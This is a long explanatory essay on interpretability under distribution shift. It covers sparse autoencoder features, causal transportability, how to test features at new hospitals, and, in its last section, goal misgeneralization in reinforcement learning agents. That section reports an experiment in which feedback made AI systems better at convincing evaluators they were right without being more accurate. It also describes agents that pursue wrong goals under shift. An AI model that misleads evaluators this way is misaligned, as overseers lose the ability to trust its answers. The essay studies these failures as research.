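Encoding, reading and use are all what statisticians call estimands, the exact quantities that would answer a question. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to name their estimands, and they sort the questions by Pearl's "causal ladder". Its lower two rungs, association and intervention, correspond to observing a variable and setting it. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

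The running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the model's activations, the two are associated. If changing those activations produces more refusals, they have a causal effect, at least on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that a different activation would have stopped one specific harmful answer, or that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. On this ladder, claims about encoding and reading are claims about association, while claims about use are claims about intervention.

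Joshi and colleagues also point out that a label depends on the examples an analyst compared, which they call the contrast set. If the honest answers in the contrast set are also formal, the evidence supports the labels "honesty" and "formality" equally well. They recommend testing a label on several contrast sets, including some in which the two concepts do not occur together.

In their audit of 186 claims, 53.5% of those they could score used language from a higher rung than the evidence, usually by one rung. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are merely conventional. The word "encodes" counted as a top-rung claim, although researchers often use it to mean that a probe can read something. (Encoding in the sense of P(h | K) is only an association.)

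Seven language models did most of the coding, each classifying every claim. Their agreement on the strength of the wording was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found 84% needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues say the result measures how readers could interpret the wording and doesn't make the underlying findings unreliable.

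None of this predicts where a finding will hold. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether transportability criteria could predict where an edit to a model will work. The formula for use suggests a partial answer for edits that set one feature to a fixed value. The average effect of such an edit on new prompts depends on the rest of the network's activity on those prompts, so a developer who has a sample of them can calculate the effect. Without a sample, the developer would need a selection diagram showing what produces the prompts and what differs between test and deployment. This is much harder to draw than a diagram of two hospitals' treatment policies.

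### Can the same data give different features?

The derivation treats h as a definite variable. A single unit in a network is one, but the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts depend on the particular training run. The autoencoder rebuilds activations from a set of directions called a dictionary, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that many different dictionaries can give the same reconstruction. Researchers call a feature identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as the order in which the features are listed.

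Even when the dictionary is fixed, different sets of active features can reconstruct the same activation. Suppose the dictionary has four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder limited to two at a time can reconstruct the activation (1.4, 1.4) exactly as 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, or as the sum of the other two. These reconstructions share no active features. A penalty on the size of the coefficients would favour the second, but the popular version that keeps the k largest coefficients has no such penalty. An exact reconstruction with at most m active features is guaranteed to be unique only if every set of 2m directions is linearly independent, which is impossible here because m is 2 and four directions in a plane are always dependent.

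Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features on some inputs. To measure the problem, they trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same activations, with different random starts. Each had 4,096 features, of which 40 could be active at once. After matching the most similar features from two runs, they divided the number active in both by the number active in either. The result was 0.40 for a small language model (roughly 23 of 40 active features shared) and 0.52 for an image network (roughly 27 of 40).

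Changes to the design raised the overlap somewhat, to 0.63 for the language model and 0.59 for the image network. A version with a more powerful encoder reached 0.997 on artificial data but was less consistent than the standard design on both real networks. Nelson and colleagues call this kind of consistency a bare minimum, since two runs that find different concepts can't both have found the model's true ones.

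They also prove that two runs will nearly agree if the autoencoder reconstructs well, the directions that are active together are nearly perpendicular, and the data is varied enough that no two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features do always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An autoencoder could therefore merge a drain with the disease even without the penalty λ‖h‖₁.

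The network's activity may therefore not determine which variable in the diagram should count as "the model's drain feature". An analyst can still keep one trained autoencoder and treat its output as h. This h is a fixed function of the image, and the conditions for encoding, reading and use apply to it. Meeting those conditions for h does not show that they hold for the feature with the same name in a retrained autoencoder, which may respond to different images.

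### Is tested usefulness enough?

Some interpretability researchers would reply that a feature doesn't need to be the true one if it is useful for the task. Joshi and colleagues attribute this pragmatic view to Neel Nanda and others, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks connected to a real goal and judge their methods by success on those tasks. This is a reasonable response to the trouble with autoencoders, because measures such as reconstruction error provide little information about what a model has learned.

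Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would allow success on the test but failure elsewhere. The drain feature, for example, would pass most tests of usefulness at hospital A, but those results would not distinguish it from a feature that responds to the lung.

The two views are closer than they seem, because the strength of the test depends on where it takes place. If a feature passes at hospital B, that is enough evidence for B, whether or not a retrained autoencoder would find the feature again. A developer who can test only at A has to assume something about how the hospitals differ. Joshi and colleagues also accept that some tasks need less than full identification. Classification can work even if researchers know the features only up to a linear remixing, and steering a model may require only the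 right group of directions, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual feature.

### Language-model features under shift

Researchers have tested features under shift more directly in language models than in medical imaging. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of single neurons in a language model from 2018. They named each neuron in the usual way, by looking for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated it most.

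In a collection of online questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date, and in novels, they described people pulling objects out of coats and briefcases. The model's weights were the same each time. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

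A list of top sentences is evidence about reading, P(K | h), for high values of h. Reading depends on which inputs are available, so the names changed with the collection. Annotators agreed that a pattern was present in 80% of the sentence sets from neurons and 82% of those from random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in one collection is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

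Features from sparse autoencoders can also fail under shift, although they were supposed to be cleaner. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on a language model's activity and tested them on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as translated text or misspelled names. Classifiers that used autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activity.

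A language model had described one feature as responding to mentions of living rooms. The feature almost perfectly identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" (AUC 0.99), but its AUC on French translations was only 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. This is a failure of encoding, because the concept was present but reached the model in different words. The feature stably encodes something narrower, the English phrase, just as the drain feature stably encodes drains.

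Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features caused the drop in performance. They asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and kept only the most relevant. On two of the datasets, this raised the AUC under shift by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem was that relevant features had stopped responding.

Features can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a small example with three hidden variables. The training data contain the first with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. On that missing pair, an autoencoder failed to recover the variables even when its training had included their true values. Sparse coding, which solves a new optimization problem for each input instead of using a trained encoder, recovered all three.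 This suggests that some failures come from the encoder and that a slower method such as sparse coding could avoid them. For a model trained on the data of Fel and colleagues, a drain in a patient without a pneumothorax is this kind of new combination.

A shift can also affect how well an autoencoder represents what the network is doing. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that a network's activity is concentrated in a limited number of directions. They find these from the average of aaᵀ, where a is the activation, and show that the directions rotate when the inputs change. An autoencoder trained on the old inputs still rebuilds activity from the old directions. If Π is the projection onto a set of directions, the mismatch is:

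Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

They prove that the avoidable part of the error in representing the new activity grows in proportion to Δ², within upper and lower limits. Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations and no further training. They tested the repair by removing the features that the explanation ranked highest and measuring how far the model's output fell, since removing features that matter should have a large effect. On prompts designed to provoke false answers from the language model GPT-2, the repair raised the normalized drop from 0.74 to 0.96. Rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered the drop to 0.44, so matching the directions isn't sufficient.

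The repair changes the direction a feature stands for, but not when the feature is active. In one prompt where the next word was "American", the three selected features seemed to push the model away from nationality words before the repair (−0.55) and towards them afterwards (+1.39). Encoding and reading were identical both times, but the effect attributed to the features changed sign. Lim and colleagues warn that keeping a feature's activations the same doesn't guarantee the same meaning or causal effect. Their method also doesn't check feature names, so a repaired dictionary could describe the drain feature's influence at hospital B more accurately and still call it "pneumothorax".

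The most encouraging evidence concerns features that researchers had already shown to affect the output. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* tests whether such features reveal when a model's answer is wrong. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier work had located the activity that carries the result of each comparison. The new method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

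1. Run the model on a new question and record the activity that should carry the intermediate result.
2. Insert that activity into runs on other questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether the outputs change as the known mechanism implies. If they do, predict that the model's answer to the new question is right.

On familiar questions, an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt identified correct answers better than counterfactual simulation, with an AUC of 0.955 against 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.856. Across five tasks with two kinds of shift each, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases and improved the average AUC by about 14% over earlier methods.

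This supports checking whether the model uses a feature rather than relying on correlation. However, the shifts altered only details that shouldn't affect the answer, and the method needs a mechanism that researchers already understand. On familiar multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, where they knew little about the mechanism, the method predicted correctness no better than the model's own confidence did. Some activity in early layers strongly affected the output but still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes it easily whether or not the final answer is right. A causal role in the original setting therefore helps but isn't enough for a feature's meaning to carry over. The method works partly because it checks whether the mechanism is still operating on each new input.

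### When the two settings only roughly match

A developer often knows that a mechanism has changed but not exactly how. If a hospital hasn't counted its drains, the formula for encoding is missing a factor, and the original theory can't be used to calculate a number. But suppose its doctors are sure that between 5% and 40% of their pneumothorax patients have a drain visible in the image. With the prevalence and the other figures from hospital A, the encoding is then between 0.05 and 0.40, and the reading is between 12% and 51%. These ranges are enough to reject the name "pneumothorax" without any data from the hospital.

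The intervals that Felekis and colleagues compute are based on causal abstraction, a more general theory of maps between causal models that preserve the effects of interventions. Researchers who look for high-level variables inside neural networks use it to connect a simple model with a detailed one. For transport, both models have the same level of detail, and the map adjusts only the mechanisms that S points at.

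If an exact map exists, it carries over every effect in the model at once, whereas the original theory needs a separate calculation for each. But several effects may each be transportable even when no single map accounts for all of them, which Felekis and colleagues call the compatibility gap. When no exact map exists, they find the one with the smallest worst-case error over a range of possible targets and convert its error into an interval for each effect. The interval can be narrower if the developer knows the direction of a change, for example that drains are rarer at the new hospital.

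In their tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the allowed range was wide enough to cover the actual shift. They worked out the practical algorithm for linear models with additive noise, and a deep image network is not a linear model. Like the original theory, the method also requires a shared causal diagram and knowledge of which mechanisms differ. Freezing both the network and the autoencoder meets these requirements for everything from the image to the score, but the developer still has to find out how the hospitals differ in everything from the patient to the image.

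## How can the prediction be tested at a new site?

Pearl and Bareinboim expect a causal diagram to have implications, typically conditional independences, that researchers can test to confirm or disconfirm it. An analyst can therefore write down what should happen to each feature at a new hospital, then check whether it does.

### Committing to a forecast

The following procedure combines steps from several published methods. It isn't an established protocol.

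1. Draw the selection diagram before seeing images or labels from the target.
2. Sort the feature relations into those that should hold, those that need reweighting with numbers from the target, and those with no guarantee.
3. Fix the measures, the value above which a feature counts as active, and the size of change that would count as a failure.
4. Collect a labelled sample from the target.
5. Compare the results with the forecast.
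6. If the forecast was wrong, revise the diagram and test the new version at another site, because the data that prompted a revision can't also test it.

Suppose that hospital B inserts chest drains later than hospital A and uses a different scanner. A model trained at A has one feature that responds to drains, one that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, and one that responds to image texture. Tests with edited images suggest that the scanner affects only the texture feature. Pneumothorax is equally common at both hospitals, and B's records show drains in 10% of patients with the disease and 2% of the others. The forecast would be:

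| Relation | At hospital A | Forecast for hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Lung-edge feature active, given disease | 80% | Holds at 80% |
| Drain feature active, given disease | 90% | Reweighted to 10% |
| Disease, given drain feature active | 70% | Reweighted to 21% |
| Texture feature active, given disease | 60% | No guarantee |

A clearly wrong prediction in any of the first three rows would count against the diagram or the analyst's account of what the features respond to. The result in the last row can't count against either, because an S arrow allows for a difference without requiring one.

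A correct forecast is weaker evidence than an incorrect one. If patients at B had smaller collapses but the scanner there showed the lung edge more sharply, the two differences could cancel and leave the rate at 80%, so the forecast would be correct even though the diagram was wrong in two places.

### Comparing a feature within each disease class

To test the first row, the analyst compares how often the feature is active at A and at B among patients with the disease, then does the same for patients without it. This tests whether the feature is independent of the hospital given disease status. Comparing all patients at once would mix in any difference in prevalence between the hospitals.

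Tests of conditional independence have a poor reputation. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if the conditioning variable is continuous, a test that controls its false alarms in every case has no power to detect any real dependence. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) illustrates why with two variables that each equal random noise plus the thirtieth decimal digit of a third variable, C. They are independent given C, but look dependent to anyone who doesn't check that digit. The paper traces false alarms in practice to more ordinary errors in estimating how each variable depends on C.

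*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that even if a test only has to control false alarms eventually, as the sample grows, there is always some real dependence that it detects barely more often than it raises a false alarm. But the paper also constructs a test that, given enough data, is almost certain to detect any dependence above a chosen size.

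The comparison within disease classes is still possible. When the conditioning variable takes only a few values, the analyst can split the patients by value and run an ordinary test in each group. Sutherland proves that such tests can control false alarms and, with enough data, detect any dependence. The difficulty remains if the diagram also requires conditioning on age or severity. Dividing patients into age bands helps, but if patients within a band are older at one hospital, the test may detect the age difference and the analyst may wrongly attribute it to the scanner.

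### How many patients the test needs

Suppose the analyst decides that a fall from 80% to 65% in the first row would be a failure. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation gives the number of diseased patients needed at each hospital:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.65)²  
= 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225  
≈ 135

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If 1.2% of patients have the disease, as with pneumonia in the NIH collection, finding 135 cases takes about 11,000 unselected images. At Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, it takes about 400.

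Smaller changes take many more patients to detect. A fall from 80% to 75% requires about 1,090 diseased patients per hospital. Testing ten features at once raises the original 135 to about 230 if the analyst divides the 5% significance level among them to limit false alarms. With 25 patients per group, as in Fel and colleagues' test set, the test would miss a fall from 80% to 65% more than three-quarters of the time.

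These figures are for detecting a failure, but the forecast in the first row is no change, which a non-significant result doesn't establish. With 135 diseased patients per hospital and an observed rate of 80% at both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −10 to +10 percentage points. To show that the rates are within 10 points of each other, the analyst would need about 275 diseased patients per hospital, assuming the true rates are equal.

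Enriched sampling reduces the number of images needed. The analyst takes every patient known to have the disease and a random sample of the rest, so 135 of each are enough to look for the 15-point fall in both classes. Choosing patients by diagnosis alone acts like a prevalence shift, so the rates within each class stay unbiased, but the analyst must recalculate the probability of disease given an active feature.

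The choice must not depend on the image in any other way. If staff look for cases only among images the model flagged, a feature that causes the model to flag images will seem to detect almost every case. Searching reports for confident diagnoses is also risky, because it favours patients whose disease is easy to see.

The labels also need to mean the same thing at both hospitals. In an example from Jones and Glocker, a language model labels images from their radiology reports, and label quality depends on the language of the report. A feature that responded identically to disease at both hospitals would then appear to fail at the one with worse labels. Taking labels from a test that doesn't depend on the X-ray, such as a CT scan for pneumothorax, would avoid this problem if both hospitals used the test for the same kinds of patients.

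### When the two sites have few patients in common

Some relations can be compared only for patients of a kind that both hospitals see. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by giving each kind of case x a weight based on how common it is in the source, p(x), and in the target, q(x):

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Any case that occurs in only one setting gets zero weight. In practice, a classifier is trained to tell the two settings apart, and the cases it can't confidently assign to either one get the most weight.

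They then split a rise in error into three parts. Suppose that half the patients at A are outpatients and half are on wards, while at B half are on wards and half are in intensive care. The model's error rate at A is 5% for outpatients and 15% on the wards, or 10% overall. At B it is 20% on the wards and 40% in intensive care, or 30% overall. The rise of 20 points consists of:

- 5 points because ward patients are harder than A's average patient (10% to 15%)
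- 5 points because the model does worse on ward patients at B than at A (15% to 20%)
- 10 points because B has intensive-care patients, whom the model never saw (20% to 30%)

Only the middle part is evidence that the relation between image and disease has changed, so only those 5 of the 20 points count against a forecast that the relation would hold.

This method would leave almost nothing to compare if applied to raw X-rays, because networks can identify the hospital from nearly every image. Cai and colleagues let the analyst replace the image with a learned feature or the label. Overlap is then much easier to achieve, since both hospitals have patients with and without the disease.

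### Using several hospitals to find what a feature responds to

With data from several sites, an analyst can look for the relations that stay the same instead of assuming them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method for this, now usually called invariant causal prediction:

1. Choose an outcome and a list of variables that might cause it.
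2. For every subset of those variables, test whether the outcome has the same relation to the subset at every site.
3. Keep only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass.

If each test wrongly rejects a true invariance at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that every variable left at the end is a direct cause of the outcome. This guarantee requires the outcome's mechanism to be the same at every site. Peters and colleagues mostly consider cases in which no hidden variable influences the outcome.

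The disease is a poor choice of outcome here because a difference in prevalence changes its mechanism directly. The feature is a better one, because the network is the same everywhere. Take the drain feature that an analyst has wrongly named "pneumothorax", and let the candidate causes be the disease and the drain. Suppose that hospital B differs from A only in treating patients later, and hospital C only in having a prevalence of 1% instead of 5%. With plenty of data, the results would be:

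| Variables held fixed | A compared with B | A compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Feature's rate differs (6.4% and 2.4%) | Feature's rate differs (6.4% and 2.9%) |
| Disease | Differs | Same |
| Drain | Same | Same |
| Disease and drain | Same | Same |
| Variables in every subset that passes | Drain | None |

Comparing sites A and B shows that the feature is mislabeled, but comparing A and C doesn't, because disease and drains are related in the same way at both A and C. An analyst who tested the feature's response to disease only at C would see no change and might then deploy the model at B. A relation can stay the same across any number of sites and still change at the next if the earlier sites didn't differ in whatever the relation depends on.

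The method fails safely in this example, returning no variables rather than the wrong one. It can also return no variables when an unrecorded scanner changes the feature's response, because every subset may then fail. Peters and colleagues suggest a version that tolerates changes to the outcome's own mechanism at a limited number of sites.

### Tracing a loss to one mechanism

When a forecast fails, the analyst has to decide which arrow in the causal diagram to revise. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide a change in performance among the diagram's mechanisms. They reweight cases from the source to estimate what performance would be if only some of the mechanisms changed, then calculate each mechanism's share of the change with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total fairly among players.

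Suppose that a new treatment policy alone would lower accuracy by 6 points, a new scanner alone by 2, and both together by 12. The policy accounts for 6 points if it changes first and 10 if it changes second, so its share of the drop is the average, 8. The scanner's share is 4.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the American Midwest and applied it to 250 patients in the South. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the Midwestern data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they trained a new model with more older patients, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This is reasonable evidence that the method can detect a known difference.

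Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, tried the same approach on brain scans from 53 people with multiple sclerosis. The model outlined lesions, and its score was the overlap with a human annotator's outline. The table gives the average change in score attributed to each mechanism, with its spread:

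| What the researchers changed | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Imaging centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

The larger share went to the right mechanism both times, but every spread is bigger than its average, so a single comparison could easily mislead. Gordaliza and colleagues call for tests on synthetic data, where the true shares are known.

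Attribution can't establish that the diagram is correct, because the calculation is based on the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts Y from X. Performance drops by the same amount whether Y causes X and Y has shifted, or X causes Y and X has shifted, but the correct attribution differs. Their method also requires data on every variable in the diagram, and it can't reweight source cases to represent a kind of patient absent from the source.

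A similar calculation can explain a change in a feature rather than in accuracy. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses Shapley values to attribute a change in one variable's distribution to the mechanisms behind it. An analyst could use this method to explain why the drain feature falls from 6.4% of patients at A to 2.4% at B. *Med-SegLens* (2026) instead examines the model's internals and reports that poor performance in a new group of patients can often be traced to particular learned features.

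### Alarms that work without labels

Labels usually arrive late, if at all, so hospitals also need checks that use images alone. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) monitor how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. They calculate these contributions for held-out source data and for new data, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUC near 0.5 means that the inputs contribute to predictions on the new data much as they did on the old. A higher AUC is a warning that the contributions have changed, and the classifier's coefficients show which inputs are responsible.

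In a linear model with independent inputs, the contribution of input j is a_j(x_j − μ_j), where a_j is its coefficient and μ_j its average. An input that the model ignores has a coefficient of zero, so it can't cause a false alarm. Testing the contributions can also detect changes that testing each input separately misses. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two inputs, then made the inputs slightly correlated without changing the distribution of either. Tests on each input found no change, while tests on the contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

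They tested the method only on tabular data and leave open whether it is useful for images. They also state that it can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, or predict how much accuracy will fall. For the drain feature, it would raise an alarm at both B and C because the feature is active less often at both, although the feature's response to disease has changed only at B. If a hospital changed only its labelling policy, the method would raise no alarm.

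*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* also tries to identify the kind of shift. The program estimates prevalence at the new site from the model's outputs, resamples the source images to match it, and then compares image features between the two sets. If resampling removes the difference, prevalence explains it; otherwise, the images have changed. With 500 test images, the program correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average and scanner shifts 89% of the time.

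This method could refute a diagram early. If an analyst predicted that only prevalence would differ, but the image features still didn't match after resampling, the diagram would probably be missing an arrow. However, the method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, so it wouldn't show which arrow to add.

### A prospective test in maize

The closest model for such a study comes from agriculture. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) examines whether an explanation learned from past years of North American maize trials matches one learned from the next year. Each new year is equivalent to a new hospital.

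Each explanation is a list of 16 numbers, one for each aspect of the environment, such as heat at flowering or water in the soil. A coarse explanation describes how these affect average yield in a given place and year. A fine one describes how they affect the relation between yield and the plants' genes. The researchers compared two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

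cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

They forecast each year using only earlier years, starting with 2019 from 2014–2018 and moving forward a year at a time. After five such splits, and before evaluating 2024, they fixed the 16 variables, the measures and the expected sign of each effect on average yield. They also predicted a cosine of 0.831 for the coarse explanation, with an 80% interval from 0.755 to 0.942.

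| Explanation | Median, 2019–2023 | Range, 2019–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Fine | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.82 | 0.27 |

The coarse result for 2024 fell inside the interval, and 14 of the 16 signs were right. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi report that both misses concerned water. The forecast was not very demanding, though, since the interval was almost as wide as the range of earlier results.

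The fine explanations failed to carry over even though they were highly reproducible within a setting. When the researchers resampled data from the same setting, the cosine between the fine explanations was 0.77 to 0.95. It was 0.01 to 0.36 between explanations from past years and those from the next year, for 2020 to 2023. A feature that looks the same in every random sample of hospital A's patients could likewise behave differently at hospital B. Random splits of the data were also misleading, giving a median of 0.51 for the fine explanations, compared with 0.30 for forward splits.

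Fine explanations don't always fail. For the moisture of the grain, their median cosine was 0.86, close to the 0.91 for coarse ones.

The audit does not test selection diagrams. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi drew none, and they assumed in their forecast that 2024 would resemble earlier years. They also built a new explanation from each target year's data, so a low cosine could result from changed conditions, refitting or estimation error, and they don't claim to know which. A hospital study with a frozen network would at least rule out refitting.

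They gave no numerical forecast for the fine explanations because the earlier results varied too much. The fine explanation carried over well to 2019 (0.82) but not at all to 2020 (0.01). A diagram would have been most useful here, and one that distinguished those two years in advance would have passed a much harder test than the one for 2024.

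## What does this imply for goal misgeneralization?

The classifiers in the earlier sections only label images. Reinforcement learning trains agents, programs that take a series of actions, by strengthening whatever behaviour earns reward. An agent can also learn a shortcut, which can then determine the goal it pursues.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated goal misgeneralization experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. It differs from a loss of ability, where the agent stops doing anything sensible, and from a badly specified reward, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores well on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an example of a badly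 specified reward, an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at getting them right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that goal misgeneralization and a badly specified reward can affect the same system.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that lost its ability to navigate under one shift and pursued the wrong goal under another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner and received repeated penalties, although it could observe them.

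Their definition also requires the agent to remain capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well after a little further tuning. A goal in this sense is a description that fits the agent's behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to contain any representation of a goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

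Langosco and colleagues always put the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level in training. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still navigated competently to the end and usually ignored the coin, though it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

The researchers repeated the training with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin in the test, and higher shares reduced it further. More variation was needed in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was originally always in the top right corner. The researchers gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

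### CoinRun as a selection diagram

Let L be the layout of the level, including where it ends, C the position of the coin, X the picture on the screen, A the place the agent makes for, and R the reward:

L → C, L → X, C → X  
X → A  
A → R, C → R  
S → C

Only the mechanism that places the coin differs between training and test. No S arrow points at R, because the reward rule is correct and identical in both settings.

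Two simple rules would explain what the agent does in training:

| Rule | Coin at the end (training) | Coin elsewhere (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 points | 10 points |
| Go right | 10 points | 10 points only if the coin is on the way |

Both rules lead to the same place and the same reward in every training level, so more levels of the same kind can't show which rule the agent has learned. Likewise, studying more patients couldn't distinguish between the two models that Bareinboim and Pearl built to fit the same data.

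The diagram shows what is missing. Once training is over, the agent's network is fixed, and C and L together d-separate A from S. The agent's behaviour in the test therefore has a transport formula:

P*(a | l) = Σ_c P(a | c, l) P*(c | l)

The second factor describes where the test levels put the coin. The first should be estimated from training, but every training level had the coin at the end, so its value is unknown for levels where the coin is elsewhere. The age formula had the same gap for New York's patients over 90.

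A developer therefore needs levels where the coin is somewhere other than the far right. The developer can test the agent on these levels to see which rule it follows, and can also include them in training so that reaching the coin earns more reward than going right.

### Choosing which levels to add

For someone training an agent, the theory's main practical use is to suggest which levels to build. The developer can draw an S arrow into each variable that training held constant or tied to another, and each arrow suggests a level. But the developer still has to choose values at which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, all with two unknowns. The model was supposed to ask the user for the unknown values and then give the answer. It also did well with one or three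 unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. A developer who had varied the number of unknowns but never tried zero would have missed the problem.

A single variation may also fail to distinguish some goals. Moving the coin separates "reach the coin" from "go right", but an agent that heads for the wall at the end of the level would behave much like one that goes right. Distinguishing those two requires changing the wall.

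In some cases the training reward doesn't determine which goal is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of the problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training setting. The paper proves that if the goals diverge substantially in other settings, and a training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, the method might produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in a new setting.

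The proof shows only that this could happen, because real training methods do favour some solutions over others. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of how a tie is broken. An agent follows fixed policy i with probability w_i, and training adjusts only these probabilities. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward r*, and the average reward is r̄, then:

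d/dt log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄)

While the average reward is below the maximum, training widens the lead of whichever of the two behaviors starts ahead. If going right is easier to learn and gets a head start, training reinforces it, even though reaching the coin would earn just as much reward.

### What competence requires an agent to know

We might hope that an agent that can handle many different settings understands its task. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a similar result about the agent's understanding of its environment. The paper measures an agent by its regret, the difference between the most utility any policy could achieve and the utility the agent achieves. Suppose an agent is told how its environment has changed, and has low regret after each of a wide class of changes to any variable. Then, for almost all decision problems,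 we can use its choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent's best choice switches. As an illustration, suppose that an agent guesses whether a machine is broken and scores 1 if it is right. The machine breaks by itself with an unknown probability p. We tell the agent that a saboteur also breaks it with probability q, so the total probability is q + (1 − q)p. An optimal agent switches its guess to "broken" when this passes 50%. If the switch comes at q = 0.375, then:

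p = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2

Repeating the exercise with the temperature set to different values gives the breakdown rate under each intervention, and enough switching points make it possible to recover the whole model.

Transportability theory determines what can be transferred when the only assumptions available are about causal structure. Neural networks may have other helpful biases, so the theory alone doesn't show that a network needs causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt show that an agent robust to all of these deployment shifts must have learned causal knowledge, regardless of which biases helped it.

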